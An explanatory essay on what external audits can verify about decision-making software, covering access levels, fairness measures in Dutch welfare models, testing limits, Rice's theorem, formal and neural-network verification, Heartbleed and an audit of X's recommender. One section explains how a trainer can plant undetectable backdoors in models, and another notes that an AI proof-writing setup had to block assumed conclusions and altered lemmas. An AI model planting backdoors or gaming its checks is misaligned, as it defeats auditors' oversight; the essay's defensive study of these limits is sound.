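# What External Audits Can Verify About Software That Makes Decisions

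## What an external audit checks and what the auditor is given

Government agencies and companies use software to score benefit claims, rank job applicants, approve loans and choose which taxpayers to examine. In an external audit, someone who neither built nor runs such a system checks it against stated criteria. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare such audits with American car regulation, where federal agencies test vehicles for safety and emissions and check manufacturers' fuel economy claims. They use "external" only for auditors hired by the operator (the company or agency that runs the system), and call regulators, journalists and non-profits third parties. Both kinds of auditor face the difficulty that someone else controls the system they are checking.

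Much of the present debate goes back to *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a law-review article by Kroll, Huey and colleagues that reached print in 2017. Legal scholars had mostly asked for transparency, above all for source code, the text that programmers write. Kroll and colleagues answered that disclosing the code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Even experts struggle to predict from code what a program will do, and a person who has read the rule still cannot tell whether the operator applied it in her own case. Disclosure is often unnecessary because cryptographic tools, among them commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, let an operator prove certain facts about a rule that stays secret. Disclosure can also do harm, for instance by showing tax cheats which signs the tax office looks for. Kroll and colleagues proposed designing systems from the start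 to leave evidence for later review. Their argument doesn't rule out disclosure being useful, and in some real cases outsiders have learned a good deal from code and related files.

### A benefits office and its program

A hypothetical city benefits office receives 50,000 claims a year. A program scores each claim from 0 to 100. The office sends every claim that scores 80 or more, about 5,000 a year, to an investigator, who may ask for bank statements or visit the claimant at home. It pays the rest without further checks.

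Rotterdam worked in much this way between 2017 and 2021. It used a program to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and investigated those at the top of the list, about 1,000 a year on average. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports described the system in 2023.

Claimants deal with the deployed system, which is the program as it runs in use, together with its settings, data, connected services and staff. In the benefits office, that includes the cut-off of 80, the income records from the tax authority, and the clerks who can overrule a referral. Any of these can change the outcome while the program stays the same. Lighthouse Reports took the results of Amsterdam's 2023 pilot of a welfare-fraud model as a sign that the city had set the cut-off too low, so that too many people were investigated. Raising the cut-off would have fixed that problem without changing the model.

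### From a question to a property

A property is a statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false, and a specification is the written list of properties the system ought to have. "Is the program fair?" does not yet name a property, because two people who agree on every fact about the program can still answer it differently. Critics of the benefits office might have any of these in mind:

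- The program never reads the claimant's nationality.
- Changing only the nationality on a claim never changes its score.
- The office sends the same share of citizens' and non-citizens' claims to investigators.
- Among the claims that reach investigators, the same share turns out to be in order for citizens and for non-citizens.

A program can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose citizens file 40,000 of the claims and non-citizens file 10,000, and the office sends 3,200 of the citizens' claims and 1,800 of the non-citizens' claims to investigators. The rates are 8 percent and 18 percent. The demographic parity gap is the difference between two groups' rates of receiving the favourable decision, which here is payment without an investigation, so the gap is 10 percentage points. The program can produce this gap without reading nationality if it reads something that tends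 to go with nationality, such as fluency in the local language.

Different measures of fairness gave opposite results for Amsterdam's original model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged 53.04 percent of non-Dutch applicants and 34.58 percent of Dutch ones, which suggests that it treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly. But 39.60 percent of the Dutch applicants it flagged were flagged wrongly, compared with 33.33 percent of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged, which suggests harsher treatment of the Dutch. Both results are correct. The published figures imply that human caseworkers judged about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 percent of the Dutch ones to warrant investigation. Because of that difference, a model can flag non-Dutch applicants more often and still be right about them more often. The city chose a third measure, the share of each whole group that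 the model wrongly flagged (17.68 percent of non-Dutch and 13.70 percent of Dutch applicants), because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. An auditor could not have found that choice in the code, because it is a policy decision that somebody has to make before the audit starts.

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, make the same demand of audits that test whether a system keeps working when conditions change. They write that the requirement has to become a specific claim before anyone can weigh the evidence. The claim must name what is being assessed, the behaviour expected of it, the conditions, and the result that counts as a pass (the acceptance criterion). For the benefits office, such a claim might read: "On all claims decided in 2026, the deployed system sent citizens' and non-citizens' claims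 to investigators at rates no more than two percentage points apart." If the gap is ten points, the claim is false, and the operator has to accept that even if it disagrees with the two-point limit. People can still argue about the limit itself because, as Kroll and colleagues point out, laws are often imprecise on purpose, so there will usually be room to dispute whether a precise property captures what the law asks for.

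### Written rules and learned rules

In some programs, a person has written the rule down. For example, a line of code might add 20 points to the score whenever the declared rent exceeds the declared income, and anyone who reads that line can see the rule. For a machine-learning model, programmers instead write a procedure that works through past cases and adjusts a large set of numbers, called model weights, until the outputs roughly match the recorded outcomes. The weights determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. Rotterdam's model used 315 variables and consisted of 500 decision trees, each a chain of up to nine questions about a person. The values at the ends of the branches were added up and scaled to give the risk score. These questions and values, which do the same job as the weights in other models, were learned from the files of people the city had investigated before. The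 training code shows how the model learned but not the rule it learned. Adding the training data isn't enough to identify the rule, since the same data can yield many different models, as Cen and Alur stress. An auditor who wants the rule therefore needs the trained model. Even then, nobody may be able to put the rule into a sentence, but Kroll (2018) argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* that such systems can still be understood, because outsiders can ask what the designers built the system to do and compare its inputs with its outputs and their consequences.

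### Reading, testing and watching

Static analysis means studying code without running it. In the benefits office, it would give the auditor a list of the fields the program reads and the places where it treats large and small amounts differently. It is less useful for checking behavior that depends on things outside the program, such as the date or the state of the tax authority's records.

Dynamic testing means running the system on chosen inputs and studying what it does. To learn how gender affected a Rotterdam risk score, Lighthouse Reports made two copies of a set of records, marked everyone in one copy as a man and everyone in the other as a woman, and ran both through the model. Each person's two records differed only in the gender field, so any difference in score came from that field.

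An auditor who cannot choose the inputs can still collect the decisions that the system makes on real cases. Kroll and colleagues rate such passive observation as less powerful than testing. A year of records from the benefits office would show the rates of 8 and 18 percent, but not whether the nationality field caused the difference. The records would also contain nothing about kinds of claim that nobody filed.

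### What changes hands

Which of these methods an auditor can use depends on what the operator provides. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. The auditor typically submits invented claims through a login, a web form or a network address and gets back scores, but receives none of the operator's files.

White-box access also gives the auditor the code, the model weights and the intermediate values that the program computes on the way to a score. The auditor either receives copies of the files or opens them on a machine at the operator's premises. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes a remote version, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. Seeing the internals improves testing too, because the auditor can learn which inputs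 the program will treat alike and avoid redundant tests.

Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the program: documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results. For the benefits office, this might be a data scientists' handbook, a spreadsheet of old investigations and the minutes of the meeting where 80 was chosen as the cut-off. Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box material, but Kroll and colleagues call a test white-box if the tester can see the code.

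Grey-box access is partial access, covering the range between black-box and white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical holder as an organisation that deploys another company's model and has the logs and settings but neither the weights nor the training data. A benefits office that bought its program from a vendor could be in this position, in which case it could not give an auditor the weights.

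The two Dutch cities show that what auditors can check depends on what they are given. Rotterdam first released the training code, the list of variables, performance evaluations and a handbook, and over the following year it added more documents and the trained model file. It refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but the web file for the charts turned out to contain the real records, without names. With the model and these records, Lighthouse Reports could measure how any variable affected the scores. It could not determine whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men, because it had no breakdown of accuracy by group.

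Amsterdam gave the journalists code and documents. For the outcomes of real cases, it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals for each group. The journalists could calculate error rates from these totals, but they had to trust the city's arithmetic. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that the numbers could in principle have been wrong or invented, though it saw no sign of this and they largely matched the city's internal reports. How much access is enough remains in dispute. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) adds that the number of queries and the auditor's computing power also matter.

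### Three strengths of result

An audit can end in a proof, a statistical estimate, or a failure to find a fault, and a report that does not distinguish between these results will mislead its readers.

If a proof shows that the benefits program computes its score only from fields other than nationality, then changing the nationality on a claim cannot change the score. This holds for every possible claim, so testing that property is unnecessary. However, the proof covers only the property it states. It doesn't show whether language fluency is a proxy for nationality, or whether a clerk looks at the passport afterwards.

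A statistical estimate gives a rate or an average with a margin of error. Suppose the auditor re-examines 400 claims drawn at random from the 5,000 that went to investigators and finds that 160 of them, or 40 percent, were in order. The true share for all 5,000 then probably lies between about 35 and 45 percent, meaning that the method gives a range containing the true share in 19 samples out of 20. Cen and Alur propose treating audits as hypothesis tests. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the system complies with the law, and decides in advance how strong the evidence against it must be. They compare the choice of presumption to the burden of proof in court, because it determines which side has to produce the evidence.

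Failing to find a fault is the weakest result, and how much it shows depends on how the auditor searched. Suppose the auditor changes the nationality on 1,000 claims and no score changes. If the auditor drew those claims at random from the year's 50,000, the result can be used to estimate how many claims are sensitive to nationality. If a share p of all claims were sensitive, the chance of missing every one of them would be (1 − p)^1000, which drops below 5 percent once p exceeds about 0.3 percent. So at most about 150 of the year's claims are likely to be affected. If the auditor picked the 1,000 claims on a hunch, this calculation doesn't apply, and the result covers only those claims. A single changed score, however, is enough to refute the statement that nationality never matters. This is why Casper and colleagues write that black-box methods can show that failures exist, but a finite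 number of queries cannot guarantee their absence without further assumptions.

All of these results also depend on how much the auditor relied on the operator's word. Kroll and colleagues cite a radiation machine that was used on patients on the strength of its manufacturer's claims, and a subtle software bug then led to six accidents and three deaths. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade audits of the most advanced AI companies on four levels by how much the auditor takes on trust. They write that an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the top level, and they consider the upper two levels not yet feasible. They also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks because the systems keep changing.

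### The claims to test

An operator or a critic of the benefits office might put any of the following claims to an auditor, and they call for different methods:

- The program has a certain property on every claim that anyone could file.
- The source code shows how the program reaches its scores.
- The program that the auditor examined is the one that scores real claims.
- The office treats groups of claimants alike on average.
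- The system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
- One particular claimant's score came from the stated rule and from her own data.
- The office applied a single secret rule, fixed in advance, to everyone.
- The scores are accurate, the reasons offered for them are the real ones, and the investigations do more good than harm.

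## Claims about every possible input

Suppose the benefits office states that changing only the nationality on any possible claim never changes the score. One changed score would refute this. To prove it, the operator has to cover every possible claim, including those nobody has filed yet, either by running the program on all of them or by reasoning about the program in general.

### The arithmetic of testing

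If the claim form has twenty yes/no questions, it can be filled in 2^20, or 1,048,576, ways. A program that scores 1,000 forms a second can score them all in under 18 minutes, and the auditor then knows its score on every possible form. With forty questions there are about 1.1 trillion possible forms, and scoring them takes 35 years. Even adding one income field to the twenty questions, in whole euros from 0 to 99,999, increases the time from 18 minutes to more than three years. Computer scientists call this growth combinatorial explosion, and Kroll and colleagues note that it affects all but the simplest programs.

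Testers therefore take samples. Suppose the auditor fills in 3,000 of the twenty-question forms at random and the program handles all of them correctly. By the same calculation as for the 1,000 nationality tests, the auditor can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.1 percent. At that rate, the program could still mishandle more than 1,000 of the possible forms. And if a programmer has written a special rule for exactly one form, the 3,000 tests have only about a 0.3 percent chance (3,000 in 1,048,576) of including it. To have a 95 percent chance, the auditor would have to test 95 percent of all the forms.

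If software mishandles one form in a million, an estimate of its average behaviour hardly changes, but a claim about every input is false. A dishonest programmer may need only one such exception. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes software misbehave on special inputs known to an attacker. Kroll and colleagues mention one that remained in Juniper's NetScreen security devices for years, even though experts had reviewed those products closely.

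Reading the code can reduce the number of tests an auditor needs. If the program uses rent and income only to check whether the rent exceeds the income, the billions of combinations fall into two classes, and one test from each class is enough. But the auditor then relies on reasoning about the code to know that the untested combinations behave the same way.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

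Some properties of programs cannot be checked by any tool that has to work on the text of every program. In the 1930s, the mathematician Alan Turing proved this for a very basic property, whether a program will ever finish running on a given input. Deciding this is called the halting problem.

No tool can always determine correctly whether a program will finish on a given input. Suppose one could, and call it H. A programmer could then write a program, D, that takes the text of any program and uses H to check whether that program would finish when run on its own text. D loops forever if H's answer is "finishes" and stops if H's answer is "loops". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of H's answer about D, so H is wrong.

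Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1951 to nearly every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem applies to properties that are behavioural, meaning they depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial, meaning some programs have them and others don't. No single procedure can correctly decide for every possible program whether it has such a property.

The proof shows that a checker of this kind would solve the halting problem. Imagine a tool that could decide, for every program, whether nationality ever changes a score. Someone who wants to know whether a program P finishes on an input x could write a scoring program that works in two steps:

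1. Run P on x and ignore the result.
2. Give foreign claimants 90 points and citizens 10.

If P never finishes, the scoring program never reaches its second step, so it produces no score for nationality to change. If P finishes, nationality does change scores. The tool's result would therefore show whether P finishes on x, and Turing proved that no tool can determine this for every P and x. With a different second step, the same construction works for any other non-trivial behavioural property.

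By contrast, a tool can check some claims about a program's text. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a tool can count. A tool can also search the benefits program for an instruction that reads the nationality field.

### Does the theorem rule out audits?

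Some writers have drawn a sweeping conclusion from these results. In a set of lecture slides, *Algorithms and The Law*, the legal scholar Desai proposes treating unlawful discrimination like a software crash. No tool can detect all possible crashes in all programs, and Desai concludes that testing an algorithm to show that it does not discriminate is "unworkable". Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

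1. No procedure decides correctly, for every program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behavioural property.
2. "Nationality never changes the score" is such a property.
3. To verify it for the benefits program, an auditor needs a procedure that decides it for every program.
4. Therefore no auditor can verify it.

The auditor needs a procedure only for the one program the office runs, not for every program. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a paper on teaching, suggests asking students which products make claims that would require deciding a behavioural property of arbitrary programs. A vendor makes such a claim when it says its tool can certify any software as free of bias, but an auditor who reports on one benefits program does not.

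Kroll and colleagues also go further than the theorem allows when they write that observers can never be certain of a property unless the designers built the system to guarantee it. An auditor can run a twenty-question program on every possible form, however the program was designed. Rotterdam's fraud model was not built for proofs either, but anyone with the model file could prove a limit on how far the gender field alone can move the total for any person, real or imagined. Each of the model's 500 decision trees has at most nine questions in a chain, and so at most 512 possible end values. A computer can work out the most that the gender field could change each tree's value, and the sum of these 500 maximums is a limit on the change in the total. The true limit may be lower, because there may be no person who triggers all the maximums at once.

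An auditor could in principle check a claim about every possible input to a benefits calculator by trying them all. A claim form has a limited number of fields of limited length, and the office can stop the program if it has not produced a score within a minute, so there are finitely many runs and each takes a finite time. Turing's and Rice's theorems do not rule this out, because they concern programs that may run forever on inputs of any length. Logicians can also construct individual programs whose behaviour no proof in a given system of logic will settle, but a benefits calculator is unlikely to be one of them.

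Testing every possible input may take too long to be practical. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) lists results showing how hard such checks can be. For example, checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann adds that these results describe the worst case and do not show that every restricted system is hard to check.

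Gumbau Mezquita answers the point about finite machines differently. He accepts that someone can check one fixed, finite system at one moment. But no procedure can decide for every statement whether it holds across all finite systems, and an AI that rewrites its own code might turn into any of them. This is a serious objection to a permanent safety certificate for such an AI, but a weaker one to an audit of the benefits program, where it means that a proof about this year's version doesn't carry over to next year's.

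Rice's theorem also allows for a tool that is never wrong but sometimes returns "don't know". A crude one could report "nationality cannot matter" when no instruction in the program reads the nationality field or any other data that might hold it, and "don't know" otherwise. It would return "don't know" for a program that reads the nationality and multiplies it by zero, even though nationality has no effect on the result. A regulator could treat "don't know" as a fail, which would give the programmer a reason to delete the unnecessary code.

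Finally, the developer can supply a proof. Finding a proof may take years of ingenuity, but a computer can check a fully written-out proof step by step. Desai similarly concludes that if the builders start with programs that are open to analysis, computer science can offer a "100% guarantee" of some facts under certain circumstances.

### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has the properties in its specification. It usually starts from invariants, which are facts that stay true whatever input the program receives. Suppose the benefits program starts each claim at 0 points and works through a list of rules. Each rule that applies adds zero or more points, and after each addition the program reduces any score above 100 to 100. The score starts between 0 and 100, and each rule keeps it in that range, because the added points cannot lower it and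 the program removes any excess. This proves, without running the program, that the score stays between 0 and 100 on every claim, however long the list of rules is.

Proofs about real programs combine thousands of steps, each showing that if one condition is true before a piece of code runs, another will be true after it. People make mistakes in proofs this long, so they write these proofs for a proof checker such as Isabelle, Coq or Lean. The checker is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from a small set of logical rules, so a reader who trusts the checker does not have to trust the proof's author.

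The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls what other programs on a computer may do. It has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly, according to *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The proof is roughly 200,000 lines long, or about 23 lines for each line of C, and the original effort took about 20 person-years. The main result is functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves according to its abstract specification (seL4 Summit programme, 2026). *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes proofs that extend to the binary code that the processor runs. Heiser (2026) calls the kernel "bug-free in a strong sense (subject to assumptions)", and one of those assumptions is that the hardware works as described.

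A proof of this kind compares a program with its specification, and the specification itself can be wrong. Suppose the specification for the benefits program requires it to compare a claimant's rent with the claimant's own income, while the law counts the income of the whole household. Even if a proof showed that the program meets this specification on every input, the program would still wrongly flag people whose partners pay the rent. Desai gives a smaller example, a sorting program that crashes whenever a number appears twice. The program is incorrect, but it satisfies a specification that forbids only wrong outputs because it never returns a wrongly sorted list.

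The specification may also cover too little of the system. In a keynote abstract for the same seL4 Summit, Anjana Rajan warned that each component may behave exactly as proved while the whole system remains unpredictable. In the benefits office, a fully verified scoring program would still produce bad scores if the income records were outdated.

### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification has remained rare because proofs take a lot of work to write, but AI is now reducing that work. Zhang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own machines, and it proved 51.67 percent of 660 theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier attempt proved 27.06 percent of a smaller selection of seL4 theorems.

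A stronger general-purpose model did better on a different body of proofs. Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, worked with Iris, a framework for proving properties of programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. They kept the statements of all 4,257 lemmas (intermediate theorems) in its core, deleted the human proofs, and had Claude Opus 4.7 write new ones without internet access. Coq checked each attempt, and the model could revise a rejected proof up to thirty times. It proved every lemma in about 380 hours of model time, 79 percent of them on the first attempt. Memory of published proofs cannot explain all of the model's success, because it also proved 72 lemmas in Lean that nobody had proved in that language.

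But the model started from definitions and statements that experts had refined over a decade. The experiment did not test whether the model could break a large claim into thousands of provable pieces, which is much of the work. The setup also had to block attempts to assume the conclusion, and it checked that the model had not dropped or altered any lemma. An AI-written proof given to an auditor could have the same flaws. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the statement as written, so the auditor should focus on reading the statement. If proofs keep taking less work to produce, a regulator will find it easier to demand them from operators.

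### What can be proved about neural networks

A neural network has no readable rules from which to build invariants. Its verifiers instead calculate how far the outputs can move when the inputs vary within a given range. Many networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero. Take a toy network with two inputs, income a and rent b, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

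- h = max(0, b − a)
- g = max(0, a − b)
- score = 20 + 40h + 40g

The auditor wants to prove that the score never reaches 80. Since h and g each lie between 0 and 1, the score cannot exceed 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. This limit is too loose to prove the claim, so a tool that stopped here would have to return "don't know". A better tool splits the problem into two cases. When the rent is at least as high as the income, g is zero, and when the rent is lower, h is zero. The score is at most 60 in both cases, which together cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so it never reaches 80. However, every unit may need such a split, and n units can produce up to 2^n cases.

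Researchers compare their tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. A verifier that two researchers produced in two months, using Claude to write the code, came second with 3,108 problems settled.

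Most of these problems concern inputs close to one particular input, for example whether a network still recognises a picture after slight changes to its pixels. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, the same as in the 2025 edition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 edition introduced a new format for writing properties, which can express statements about more than one run of a network. Auditors need this for claims such as "changing only the nationality never changes the score", which compares two runs.

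Language models are much larger, and they produce a probability for each possible response. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes one prompt and explores the possible responses, starting with the most likely. A separate checking program decides whether each complete response is acceptable. If the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 70 percent and the unacceptable ones 5 percent, the model's true chance of giving an acceptable response is between 70 and 95 percent. Further exploration narrows the range. Wadhwa and colleagues applied the tool to models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. The range is certain for that prompt, but it depends on the checking program's judgments, and the program may misjudge what is harmful.

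The larger the network, the smaller the set of inputs that these tools try to cover:

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove | Inputs covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold | All states within set limits, each described by 2 to 6 numbers | Ladner and colleagues |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same | One picture, with each colour value shifted by at most 1/255 of its range | Ladner and colleagues |
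| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same | One picture, with between one and all of its pixels changed | Ladner and colleagues |
| Language models | 4 to 70 billion | Limits on the chance of an acceptable response | One prompt | Wadhwa and colleagues |

A benefits model with a few dozen fields and a few thousand parameters is closest to the top row, so it may be possible to prove something about how it handles every possible claim. Nobody has a comparable method for a large language model that reads free-text letters from claimants.

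The verifiers also produce errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-place tool that were wrong or lacked a required counterexample, and one from the winner. Many tools treat arithmetic as exact, but real computers round numbers, which can matter when an output is very close to a limit. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that others can check whenever a tool reports that a property holds.

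### Planted faults that no efficient test can find

A network can be hard to check because of its size, or because a dishonest developer deliberately made it so. In 2022 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, the person who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. Whoever holds the secret key can then change the model's decision by altering an input slightly. An auditor who can only send inputs has no realistic chance of finding even one on which the tampered model differs from an honest one. For some kinds of model, having all the weights does not help the auditor detect the backdoor either.

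This also limits verification. Suppose a fast and reliable tool could prove that the honest version of such a model withstands slight changes to its inputs. It could not prove this for the tampered version, because it would be false, so the tool's results would distinguish the two versions. No efficient test can do that, so the tool must return "don't know" for the honest version as well.

One reply is that the theorem shows what a dishonest trainer could do but not how common such backdoors are, and that the result for auditors who hold the weights covers only particular training methods. Other replies propose defenses that do not require finding the backdoor. A buyer can demand proof that the developer followed an agreed training procedure, with random numbers that the developer did not choose. Later research has also shown that in some settings a defender can disable a backdoor without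 locating it.

A buyer can also insist on a network that a verifier can certify, because a proof that no small change to an input alters a decision rules out any backdoor that works through such changes. Developers can train networks to be easier to certify, but the guarantees remain partial. Ladner and colleagues describe an image classifier trained this way that labelled 83.5 percent of 10,000 test pictures correctly. The verifier could guarantee a correct label under slight changes for 66.0 percent of the pictures, and it ran out of time on 6.6 percent.

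## What source code shows and leaves out

A proof settles a property that somebody has already written down. An auditor who reads the source code can also come across things that nobody thought to ask about. Suppose the benefits program contains these lines:

```
if rent > income:               add 20 points
if postcode is in RISK_AREAS:   add AREA_POINTS
if claim number is 4471902:     set score to 0
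```

The auditor learns that the program uses the claimant's rent, income, postcode and claim number. The first line is the familiar rule about rent and income, written out in full. The third makes an exception for a single claim. A programmer may have added it for a test and forgotten it, or wanted to protect a friend. Random tests would almost certainly miss this exception, but someone reading the code can spot it in seconds.

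The line about postcodes is less informative. The program adds points for living in certain areas, but it reads the list of areas and the number of points from another file. Without that file, the auditor cannot work out even roughly how many claimants the rule affects.

Even an auditor who has every file can misjudge what a program does. Kroll and colleagues point out that the same line of code can behave differently with another version of the ready-made software it relies on. Programmers can also hide what their code does on purpose. Kroll and colleagues mention annual contests for code that appears to do a simple job while secretly doing something else, such as miscounting votes. As with testing, finding nothing wrong in the code is therefore much weaker evidence than finding a rule against foreign claimants.

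### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic, and anyone can read its code. In 2012 its developers added a feature called heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. The new code did not check whether the stated length was correct. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive about that much of the server's memory. That memory could contain passwords and the server's private encryption keys, as *Attack of the week OpenSSL Heartbleed* (2014) explains.

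*How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that the Heartbleed bug stayed in OpenSSL's code for two years, although it was of a well-known type and took only a few lines to fix. Most automatic bug-finding tools missed it. One of them, Coverity, reported 151 defects in OpenSSL but not this one (*Heartbleed and Static Analysis* describes a programming class that went through the list). To catch it, a tool has to recognise that the message came from an outsider, who may be lying about its length. *Detecting Heartbleed with static analysis*, from Coverity's maker, Synopsys, explains that OpenSSL's code does not make this obvious. Wheeler adds that the fault was a missing check. A tool that measures how much of a program the tests have run would not reveal a missing check, because it only identifies untested lines among those already written.

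Still, a Google team found the bug on 21 March 2014 in a source code review. Twelve days later, engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it independently by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs. Google's reviewers were outsiders who could read the code because OpenSSL publishes it. But publishing code does not ensure that anyone will review it. Wheeler notes that at the time only one person worked on OpenSSL full-time.

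### An audit of X's recommender

OpenSSL's reviewers at least had all the code, but outsiders have only part of the system that Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited. That system is the recommender that chooses and orders posts for the "For You" timeline on X, formerly Twitter. X first published code for it in March 2023 and updated that code substantially in July 2023 and September 2025. Audits that inspect source code are rare. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, of which only one, a study of news apps, had inspected source code directly.

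The release contains about 615,000 lines. At five seconds a line, one person would need more than 100 working days to read it. Bekavac and Mayer instead started from the finished timeline and worked backwards, in a procedure they call a backwards walk:

1. They used X's public statements to list components that seemed to be active or new, among them Grok, X's large language model. They relied on these statements only to decide where to look.
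2. They found the code that assembles the timeline and followed its connections to each of these components.
3. They checked whether the published system ever calls the component, and set it aside if not. This is the reachability check.
4. They traced each piece of information that the component uses back to its origin. Where the trail led to something that X had not published, they recorded a dead end.
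5. They put each component into one of four classes.

In Class I (fully inspectable), X has published both the logic and the numbers. For example, one formula turns an account's raw reputation r, calculated from who follows whom, into a score of 130 + 5.21 ln(r), rounded and kept between 0 and 100. An account with an r of one in a million scores 58, before a penalty for accounts that follow far more people than follow them. In Class II (parameter-dependent), the logic is visible but the production numbers are not, as with the postcode rule in the benefits program. In Class III (interface only), the code calls an outside service or model, and a reader can see what comes back but not how the service produced it. In Class IV (opaque), the code contains only a name.

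### One reply on its way to the timeline

Bekavac and Mayer illustrate the classes with a reply from a user who has a blue checkmark. The system is evaluating the reply for a viewer who does not follow its author.

1. **Finding the reply.** A service merges posts from about 35 sources outside the viewer's own network. The merging code is visible, but the settings that determine which sources run are not (Class II). Several sources query outside indexes (Class III).
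2. **First filters.** The system drops posts more than 48 hours old, duplicates, and posts that the viewer has already seen. These rules are fully visible (Class I).
3. **Adding information.** The system attaches the author's checkmark status, a measure of how well the post matches the viewer's interests and, if X has switched this on, Grok's labels. All of this comes from outside services (Class III).
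4. **Scoring.** A model called Navi predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Navi itself is in Class III and the weights are in Class II. The code then multiplies the total by one factor because the viewer does not follow the author, and by another because the post is a reply (both Class II).
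5. **Second filters.** If switched on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. A reader can see the filters (Class II) but not how Grok chose the labels (Class III).
6. **Assembling the page.** The system inserts advertisements, account recommendations and other modules at fixed positions (Class I). One module, a video carousel, depends on a product whose code is missing altogether (Class IV).

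Both factors in the scoring step have a default value of 0.75, so the reply keeps 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 of its score. If it started with 2.0 points, it would end with 1.125 and rank below an ordinary post with 1.2 points from an account the viewer follows. But X can replace the defaults while the system is running and use different values for different groups of users. The audit therefore establishes that the code can lower the scores of replies from strangers, but not that X lowers them by 44 percent, or at all.

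### Weights of zero

The code has 30 weights for combining predictions of different kinds of engagement, and every one has a default of zero. With those values all posts would score zero, so the defaults don't show how X ranks posts. This omission matters because different weights can reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a viewer has a 20 percent chance of liking post A and a 1 percent chance of replying to it, and for post B the chances are 5 and 4 percent. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.09, so A ranks higher. In 2023 a file in a companion release gave replies 27 times the weight of likes. With that ratio, A scores 0.47 and B scores 1.13, so B ranks higher.

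The code sets a permitted range for each weight. The weight for reporting a post runs from −20,000 to 0, so reports can't raise a score as long as the weight used in production stays within that range. The five weights for time spent on a post can't be negative. However, 22 of the 30 weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so an auditor can't tell from the code whether X rewards or punishes those behaviours.

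### Thirteen dead ends

The production weights are one of 13 dead ends that Bekavac and Mayer found in code that the published system reaches. Each leaves a different question open:

| Missing from the release | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The Navi ranking model | How does X score posts, and how much do checkmarks and Grok's labels count? |
| Phoenix, an alternative ranking model | Does Phoenix rank posts, and how? |
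| The services that supply interest-similarity scores | How do a viewer's interests enter the ranking? |
| Settings and data for the reputation score | How does an account's reputation enter the ranking? |
| Production values of the 30 weights | Which kinds of engagement does X reward? |
| On/off switches for Grok's labels, Phoenix and other parts | Which components run at all? |
| Grok's prompts and model | How does Grok produce its labels? |
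| Definitions of Grok's labels | Which labels exist, and what do the political ones mean? |
| Identification numbers of Grok's topics | Which topic does each score refer to? |
| The source of the list of "evergreen" posts | Why does X give these posts extra routes to viewers? |
| The process that fills the index of evergreen videos | Which videos can the system retrieve whatever their age? |
| The source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks | How does X assign them? |
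| The product behind the video carousel | Which filters and ranking apply to its videos? |

X could easily close some of these gaps by publishing the weights and switches as a list of numbers. Other gaps involve trade secrets, or moderation rules that spammers could exploit. Bekavac and Mayer point out that outsiders can't judge from the release whether such reasons justify a particular omission.

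### Code that no longer runs

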